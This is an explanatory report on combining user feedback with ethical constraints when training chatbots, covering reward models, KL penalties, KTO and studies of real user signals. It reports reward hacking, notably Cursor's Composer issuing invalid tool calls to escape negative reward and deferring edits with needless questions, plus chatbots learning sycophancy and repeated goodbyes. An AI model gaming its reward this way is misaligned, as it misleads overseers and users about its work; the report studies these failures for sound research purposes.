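# Combining user feedback with explicit ethical constraints in language model training

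## What is being trained, and why two signals are combined

Developers can train the language models behind chatbots by combining user feedback with explicit ethical constraints. User feedback means the signals people leave while using a deployed model, such as a thumbs up, a heart, an edit they keep, or a complaint in the next message. An ethical constraint is a requirement that the developer states separately from what users like, for example, that replies must not encourage people to harm themselves. Developers want the feedback because it comes from the people who use the product, but those people sometimes reward replies that flatter them or help with something dangerous, so developers add the constraints.

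The method is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train the first ChatGPT, and it reuses most of RLHF's components.

### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge quantity of writing from the internet. The resulting "base model" will continue whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

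That further training starts with supervised examples. Developers show the model questions with good answers, and it learns to produce similar text. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers are ideal responses that humans or existing models wrote.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. From this stage on, the model is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Unlike supervised training, which pushes the model towards one given answer word by word, reinforcement learning works on whole replies and also trains the model away from low-scoring ones.

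A program can often check a sum or a piece of code and supply the reward. But it can't check whether a reply to an anxious person was good, so that reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

### RLHF in outline

In RLHF, that somebody is usually an annotator, a person paid to compare or label replies under written guidelines. The annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert thinks such data works in large part because picking is much easier than writing a good reply from scratch.

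Training needs a number, though, and a pile of choices is not a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first reply a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance.

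A reward model is a model that predicts such a score for a reply it has never seen. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising a loss, a measure of error, which for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose and $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected. If the model puts the chosen reply one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that reply one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the fitting process shifts the scores accordingly.

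The policy then trains against the reward model, which only approximates human judgement, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding the model's mistakes. Lambert describes a typical run in which the reward keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while, peaks, and then declines. The policy may have learned to write long, confident answers that are no more useful than before, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to score well. Raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted is called reward hacking.

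The standard brake is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $\pi$ has moved from another, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose only two replies are possible. If the starting model gave each a probability of 50% and the policy now gives one of them 90%, the divergence is 0.37. If the starting model gave that reply only 1%, the same policy has a divergence of 3.82. So the penalty is largest when the policy favours replies that the starting model would almost never have written. The reward model had the least training data on such replies and makes the most errors on them.

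Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty. It slows over-optimisation but does not stop it. It also has no ethical content, since it discourages any move away from the starting model, whether for better or worse.

### Annotators, AI graders and users

The judgements can also come from two sources other than annotators. One is an AI grader, a language model instructed to judge replies. The best-known early case is Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model reads two replies and a principle from a written list, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar, sometimes more than ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data has little noise but is biased. For example, language models used as judges tend to prefer their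 own answers.

Users are the other source. Their feedback is a by-product of using the service, so it costs nothing to label. It also arrives continuously and concerns the product people actually use. The main argument for it, though, is that it reflects users' own judgement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that RLHF optimises preferences which researchers have defined and annotators have applied, and that ordinary users have other goals and values. Their team at Meta trained a user-signal reward model, which is fitted to user feedback instead of annotators' comparisons, on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions in the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, but that was enough to train on. In an A/B test, a trial that randomly gives users one of several versions, the policy trained most strongly towards hearts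 received 28% more of them than the baseline.

So the signal is cheap and it moves behaviour. The difficulty is what else it moves.

### Why user feedback needs a second signal

People seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has declined to help them, even when it was right to decline, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals as a result. *WildReward* (2026), which mines feedback from real conversations with chatbots, also reports that users often respond negatively when the model correctly refuses a sensitive request. More data of the same kind would not help, because users' reactions, though accurately reported, are a poor guide to whether a refusal was justified.

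A missing signal is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't prove that a reply was bad. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper on passive signals such as copying a reply, gives the example of a satisfied user who doesn't copy anything. Some kinds of reply also attract more reactions than others, whatever their quality, and hardly anyone copies text from open conversation.

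Another problem is reward hacking. Users of Meta AI often gave a heart when ending a conversation, and the policy learned the association. The resulting failure was easy to spot. In the version optimized most strongly for hearts, "bye" appeared in 2.8% of replies, compared with 0.72% in the baseline, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished.

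Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is harder to detect from metrics because users may like it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. The update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so its contribution to the problem is unknown.

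The case is awkward because OpenAI was already weighing user feedback against other rewards when it trained ChatGPT, including safety and agreement with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The balance between these signals was wrong.

One response is to rely less on user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Meta team trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering and made annotators' preferences the main reward. They ended up using only two user-signal models, and only to select training examples. They call the effective use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. This is much more cautious than Meta's report on hearts a year earlier.

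But going back to annotators does not by itself bring in ethics, because their comparisons reflect whatever criterion they were asked to apply. In Nie and colleagues' project, annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and separate safety filters and reviews protected against harm.

A single overall ranking hides how annotators weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply answers in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide how much each quality matters. Dai and colleagues asked for the two rankings separately and used them to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that predicts how badly a reply breaks the rules. Developers can then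 set the trade-off explicitly in the training objective.

### The general objective

With a reward from users and a cost from the rules, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_{\text{user}}(x,y) + \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y) \Big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

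- $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from.
- $x$ is a prompt from the training set, with the conversation so far, and $y$ is a reply that the policy writes to it.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, that is, the average over prompts and, in the first bracket, over the policy's replies to them.
- $r_{\text{user}}$ is the score from the user-signal reward model.
- $r_k$ stands for any other reward, such as helpfulness as annotators judge it, and $w_k$ is its weight.
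- $c$ is the cost. Higher is worse.
- $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, which fixes how much reward one unit of cost cancels.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Papers often write the same objective as a loss to minimise. This changes only the signs, because any policy that maximises $J$ also minimises $-J$. Dai and colleagues, for example, minimise the expected cost, multiplied by $\lambda$, minus the expected reward. Han and colleagues use a safety score that rises as replies get safer, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

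Developers can also include ethics without using a weighted term. One way is to set a limit on expected cost and maximise reward within it, as Dai and colleagues do. Another is to use a priority rule, comparing replies on the ethical score first and then using user reward to choose among only those that pass.

Another option is to filter the training data and leave the objective unchanged. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, cites work on the dialogue model Sparrow, whose developers fine-tuned it on preferred dialogues that people had judged to comply with a set of rules. Filtering is simple, but removing examples from the data does not necessarily remove their effect on the reward. When Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that biased their reward model against refusals, the bias shrank only marginally, and they relied on a separate safety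 reward instead.

The rest of this report uses a small example with invented numbers. A user writes, "I stopped my medication and feel great", and the policy can give one of three replies.

| Reply | What it does | User reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cheers the user on | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | Is warm, and urges a call to the doctor | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | Refuses to discuss it | 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the policy starts out giving A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Its expected user reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65, and its expected cost, calculated the same way, is 0.43. Without the KL penalty, a policy trained to the optimum on either score alone never gives B. If it is trained only on user reward, it always gives A, for an expected reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8. If it is trained only on cost, it always gives C, which brings the cost to zero but leaves a person who has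 just stopped taking their medication without an answer.

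## Choosing a user signal and building a reward from it

Developers have to compute the user reward from something people did, and which behavior they choose decides much of what the policy learns. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions because they wanted a signal that was plentiful, correlated with long-term satisfaction, and clearly positive or negative. Few signals meet all three conditions, because the common ones tend to be ambiguous.

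| Signal | How common it is | How soon it arrives | What it plausibly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions (hearts, thumbs) | Rare: about one heart per thousand messages in Meta AI | Seconds | Strong liking or dislike, often of tone |
| Continuing or leaving | Every reply | Seconds to minutes | Interest, or a problem still unsolved |
| Regenerating a reply | Occasional, as it takes a deliberate click | Seconds | Dissatisfaction with that reply |
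| Edits kept | Every suggested edit, in tools that make edits | Seconds to an hour or so | Whether the work was usable |
| Written complaints | 17% of follow-up messages in the sample behind *WildReward* | The next message | A particular fault |
| Return visits | Every user, but not every reply | Days or weeks | The product as a whole |

### What the signals measure

Reactions have the clearest meaning, and there is some evidence that they correlate with satisfaction. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week, controlling for how much they had used the chatbot that day. A ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, the same increase in thumbs up with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who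 already like a product may both react more and come back more. Few users react, however. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% and note that these users' opinions are often extreme.

Whether the user keeps talking is a far more plentiful signal, but people may stay because they enjoy the conversation or because the chatbot still hasn't answered their question. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used several such signals to steer a dialogue model. Annotators rated some of the results above the baseline, but the signals that favoured long conversations also produced more controversial and unfriendly messages. Rewarding any user reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond to provocation. A signal that combined length with joy in the user's response reduced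 both problems.

Long conversations don't reliably bring people back, either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the chatbot Zo, found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average. Rewarding length may therefore reduce return visits. Rewarding return visits directly is hard, because a visit next week depends on dozens of replies and on much else in the person's life. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model than reactions.

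*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, a chatbot that Meta fine-tuned on conversations and feedback from its predecessor's public release. It beat that predecessor in human evaluations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports results from the chat app Chai, where a reward model predicting that the user would continue the conversation raised 30-day retention by 12%. The increase was 25% with a model predicting that the user would not regenerate the reply, and 30% with one predicting both. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

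Chai's result suggests that regenerating a reply is more informative than continuing the conversation, at least about which users stay. A user who asks for another version has rejected one particular reply, so it is fairly clear what the signal refers to. Keeping an edit is similarly specific, and it is closer to a judgment of usefulness because someone who keeps code has a reason to check that it works. Researchers are also looking for signals that require no effort from users. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements helped reward models predict which of two replies people preferred, on a set of only 695 comparisons.

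Users' follow-up messages are the richest signal, and most studies of them draw on WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *WildReward* used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found more feedback. In 26.5% of all user messages, or 36% excluding opening messages, users tried again with some correction or clarification. This share is higher probably because they counted any refinement of a request, whether or not the user complained. Both studies found very little praise. Jin and colleagues also found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were further attempts to get a better answer, which is one more reason not to treat a long conversation as a sign of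 satisfaction.

### A classifier that predicts the signal

The simplest way to turn a signal into a reward is to train a classifier to predict it. The classifier reads the conversation and the reply and outputs a probability $p$ that the user will, say, leave a heart. Let $s$ be 1 if the user left one and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is the cross-entropy,

$$-\big[\,s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\big].$$

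If the classifier predicts an 80% chance of a heart, the loss is 0.22 when the user gives one and 1.61 when they don't. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss doesn't need a second reply for comparison, so it suits a deployed chatbot, where a person normally sees only one reply.

Han and colleagues fitted such a classifier to a million replies, giving it up to ten turns of conversation as context. They tested it on conversations from after the last training example. It scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart higher than a randomly chosen reply without one 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

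Training a classifier on single replies is harder than training it on pairs. When two replies to the same prompt are compared, any difference in the judgement must come from the replies, whereas a heart on a single reply may be a response to something the chatbot wrote three turns earlier, or to the user's own good news. To measure how much accuracy is lost, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of annotators' comparisons, randomly discarded one reply from each pair, and labelled the remaining one good or bad. A classifier trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a standard reward model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

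That result is encouraging but overstates how well user feedback works, because every "bad" label in the experiment came from an annotator who had rejected the reply. In the heart data, a 0 means only that nobody pressed anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* proposes estimating which of four hidden groups each example belongs to, instead of treating every missing reaction as a dislike.

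### Calibration after upsampling

Rare signals create another difficulty. If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a classifier can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set in which 10% of the replies had hearts. This upsampling gives the classifier more to learn from but also teaches it the wrong base rate.

The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In reality the odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Upsampling has multiplied them by 999/9 = 111, and if the sampling within each class was random, it multiplies the odds for every individual reply by the same factor. To recover the true probability $p$ from the classifier's score $q$, one divides the odds by 111:

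$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{111}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111, a probability of about 0.9%.

The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so a developer who samples four replies and keeps the best will keep the same one with or without it. But it does change which replies pass a fixed threshold. A rule that accepts only replies with at least a 5% chance of a heart would accept replies whose real chance is about 0.05% if it used uncorrected scores.

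The correction also matters when developers add the score to another term. Suppose the user rewards in the medication example came from an upsampled classifier. The score for reply A, which cheers the user on, is corrected from 0.9 to 0.075. Reply B, which warmly urges a call to the doctor, goes from 0.6 to 0.013, and reply C, the refusal, goes from 0.1 to 0.001. The order stays the same, but the best reply changes once the cost is subtracted with a penalty weight of 1. It is B on the uncorrected scores, at 0.5, and C on the corrected ones, at 0.001, because the correction makes every user reward tiny compared with the costs. Neither scale is the right one for ethics, but a penalty weight tuned on one will not carry over to the other.

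Using the log-odds as the reward avoids part of the problem, because on that scale the correction subtracts the same number, 4.7, from every reply, which does not change which policy is best. Thresholds still need the correction.

### Learning from unpaired good and bad labels

A classifier is only half the job, since the policy still has to train against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy straight from pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Users seldom supply pairs, however. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method that needs only single replies with a label, good or bad. They named it Kahneman–Tversky Optimization after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses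 from a reference point, and feel losses more strongly. The loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad
v(x,y) = \begin{cases} a_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\ a_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

- $\rho = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ measures how much more probable the reply has become since training began.
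- $z_0$ is the reference point, the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. A reply counts as a gain only if its $\rho$ is above this.
- $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. It flattens out at both ends, so very large gains and losses add little.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens. A higher value keeps the policy closer to the starting model.
- $a_D$ and $a_U$ are the weights on good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples. The paper writes them as $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, but they have nothing to do with the penalty weight on ethical cost. The term $a_y$ is whichever of the two applies, and only keeps the loss from going below zero.

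With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights equal to 1, the loss on any example is 0.5 before training, because $\rho$ and $z_0$ are both 0. If training makes a good reply 7.4 times as probable, $\rho$ rises to 2. The loss then falls to 0.46 if $z_0$ rises only to 0.5, but stays at 0.5 if $z_0$ also rises to 2. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by matching prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. A policy that has made cheerful phrases more probable everywhere will raise this estimate too, so to lower the loss it has to learn what makes a reply good for its particular prompt.

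In experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, despite using less informative labels. In one test on the model Mistral-7B, a language model acting as judge rated the DPO-trained version's replies above reference answers 60% of the time. The figure was 63% for KTO trained on one reply per prompt, with 72% less data. The margins of error overlap, so the result is best read as KTO doing as well as DPO with much less data. All of this data came from existing preference datasets, not from the reactions of people using a product.

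KTO can also handle imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that the good examples, in total, count for between 1 and 4/3 times as much as the bad. With one good example for every ten bad ones, each good example would get 10 to 13 times the weight of a bad one. In one experiment, they discarded 90% of the good examples and KTO still outperformed DPO. Hearts are a hundred times scarcer than the good examples in the one-to-ten case, so the rule would give each heart a weight of about 1,000, far outside anything they tested. KTO seems better suited to a product that collects both thumbs up and thumbs down. For goals such as preventing toxic replies, the advice reverses, and the bad examples should carry more total weight.

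Because the S-curve is flat at the extremes, KTO largely ignores an example whose label clashes strongly with what the policy already does. This protects it from mislabelled data, which is common in user feedback, but it may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. For a developer who wants ethical constraints, it matters more that KTO produces no separate reward model for the user signal, so there is no user score to weigh against a score for ethical violations. The developer has to build the constraints into the labels, for instance by marking a harmful reply as bad even though the user gave it a thumbs up.

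### Learning from what users write next

Users who complain in writing often explain what was wrong with a reply, which a thumbs down can't convey. One approach is to reduce the written complaint to a score anyway. *WildReward* used a language model to sort follow-up messages by level of satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and kept 186,000 examples on a scale from 1 (the user rejects the reply) to 4 (the user is explicitly satisfied). Its reward model estimates the probability that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3, with a cross-entropy loss on each, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. *WildReward* used these scores to build new DPO pairs from the policy's own replies during training, which raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. Using ArmoRM,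 a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4.

Small errors in interpreting complaints can have large effects on the reward model. Among 186,000 labels, the team found and corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Training with this correction raised the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a dangerous answer from 29% to 90%, but lowered its accuracy at preferring the helpful answer to a harmless request from 97% to 72%.

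Jin and colleagues tried to keep more of what the user had written. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, has two forms. In the first, the model rewrites a reply in response to the user's comment on it, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, meant for requests that drew no comment, the model writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them using a short profile drawn from that user's past conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a preference pair. The profile is also included in the policy's prompt during training.

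They judged the results by having a language model compare replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 32.5% of the comparisons, and after training on rewrites it won 52.0%. In a control, the model rewrote its replies without reading the user's comment, and that version won 46.3%. This suggests that about 14 of the nearly 20 points came from practice at rewriting, and only the remaining 6 or so from what users had written. Filtering mattered more than the comments, because almost the whole gain disappeared when the team stopped discarding low-quality rewrites. The filter relied on a reward model, so user comments had not removed the need for one.

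*DRIFT* builds its training pairs from complaints, which are more common than praise. In its data, about 12% of conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. For each DPO pair, Wang and colleagues used the reply that drew a complaint as the rejected example and had the current policy write the chosen one, given the complaint. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 38% to 47%. A rival method that used praised replies as the chosen examples lowered it to 21%. This suggests that replies that satisfied users are not always good examples to train on, especially when an older model wrote them.

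Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with scores, pairs and rewrites. They show the model the user's next message, $o$, and ask how probable each word of its earlier reply would have been had it known what was coming. For the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word), the training signal is

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

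where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and objects. If the objection lowers the probability of one of the surplus words from 50% to 10%, its signal is −1.6, and training makes that word less likely in such a context. An unrelated next message leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged, so the model learns little from it. The authors call this self-distillation, because the model with hindsight teaches the model without it.

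They trained on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9% to 46.1%, though Qwen3-4B lost about a point on difficult coding and mathematics prompts. With conversations picked at random from WildChat, the gain for Qwen3-8B shrank to 1.4 points. They acknowledge that the method cannot tell a fair correction from pressure to behave badly, so a user who objects to a refusal teaches the model not to refuse. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that the model reads in hindsight, but did not test this.

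A single message can also mix several kinds of feedback. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into corrections that any valid answer would need, refinements that suit only some situations, and material the model should not learn from. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real conversations, the shares were 19%, 43% and 38%. Corrections change the model's default behaviour, while a second component learns when a refinement applies. On a benchmark with simulated users, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for plain self-distillation. On real conversations the gains were smaller, about one point in win rate for a 14-billion-parameter model. This may be partly because simulated users are too helpful. Li and colleagues judged the first feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated tasks but only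 50% of the real ones. For that reason, results from simulated users, which are common in this literature, should carry less weight.

### Cursor's real-time reinforcement learning

The fullest public account of training on user signals in a live product comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

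$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the policy does best by staying silent whenever the chance is below 25%. This builds the threshold into the reward. A separate classifier that filtered suggestions at 25% would need well-calibrated probabilities, and the policy does not. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplied together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The benefit was fewer interruptions.

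Cursor then applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that coding models normally train in simulated environments, where the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Cursor trained Composer on live use so that it would not have to simulate either.

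Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts what users did into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to check whether anything has become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because the rewards reflect the behaviour of the version people were using. Data from an older version adds error to an already noisy signal and makes over-optimisation more likely.

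In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, and the first two gains are modest, but both are improvements and they come from different signals, the code users kept and the messages they wrote.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, the model must issue a correctly formed instruction, known as a tool call. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, reasonably treating it as faulty data. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor responded by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

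The other hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. So it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged asking another, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it has not published the new formula.

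Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users trying to get work done won't put up with it, and each hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want. For code this is often close to true, because a programmer soon finds out whether an edit works. It is much less true for a chatbot that flatters people, because users who are pleased by the flattery don't report it as a problem.

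Even for code, the feedback will change as tasks get longer. Feedback on Composer's suggested edits mostly arrives within an hour. Cursor expects future models to work in the background for hours at a time, so users would give feedback less often, and each response would judge a finished piece of work.

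## Testing whether the feedback is reliable

Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel with a sister may never learn whether the advice was good, yet a thumbs up on that advice enters the loss in the same way as a programmer's decision to keep an edit. Treating both as evidence of quality makes sense only under four assumptions:

- Users can tell good replies from bad ones.
- They judge a reply after they know its consequences.
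- They answer sincerely.
- They react to the reply and not to the situation around it.

None of these holds fully. How much that matters depends on whether the resulting errors are random or lean in one direction.

### Random error and bias

Suppose that users who judged perfectly would approve of an honest reply 70% of the time and a flattering one 50% of the time. Now let 20% of the labels flip at random, because people press the wrong button or a program misreads their comments. If the true approval rate is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels flips, the measured rate is

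$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

The honest reply now scores 0.62 and the flattering one 0.50. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.12, but the honest reply still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half. A developer needs about three times as many ratings to detect the smaller gap with the same confidence.

Suppose instead that nobody presses the wrong button, but half of the people who should object to the flattering reply approve of it because it pleases them. Its measured approval is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than the honest reply's, which stays at 0.70. The flattering reply scores higher about three times in four with 100 ratings of each reply, and more than 99 times in 100 with 1,000 ratings of each. Collecting more ratings therefore makes the wrong ranking more likely, and a reward model could predict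 these ratings perfectly and still put the two replies in the wrong order.

There is some evidence that reward models cope well with random errors in their training labels. Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the AI characters on Instagram and WhatsApp, had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a label picked at random from the three. On test pairs with unanimous labels, both were about 71% accurate, compared with 67% for a model without this training. On test pairs with a single random label, their advantage over that model almost disappeared. The noisy labels were good enough for training but too noisy for measuring whether it had worked, so a developer with noisy feedback also needs a smaller set of carefully checked labels for testing.

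### Judging what users can't see, or don't want to

Users sometimes lack the facts they need to judge a model's work. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that keep training on their users' reactions. Each simulated day, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp varied the judge over 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. In most runs, the model shopped for a simulated user who knew whether the purchase was right. In others, it worked in customer service for an airline and a retailer. The customer, played by Gemini 3 Flash, could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the task was done.

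These customers often sincerely thanked the model for work it had not done. A separate model read their messages and accepted the attempts that seemed to have satisfied them, but 80% of those attempts had failed. Over 30 days, the larger model's completion rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered the overall rate, to 13%, so the feedback accounts for only part of the fall. The difference is clearest on airline tasks, where the larger model finished at 35% when trained on true outcomes and 2% when trained on customers' reactions.

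Before any training, airline customers seemed satisfied after 6% of the completed tasks and 30% of the failed ones, so apparent satisfaction was negatively correlated with success. This may be partly because the correct response to some airline requests is to refuse them.

In other cases users have all the facts and still prefer the worse reply. The best evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that these posters had, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

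Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how people respond to such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the model 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

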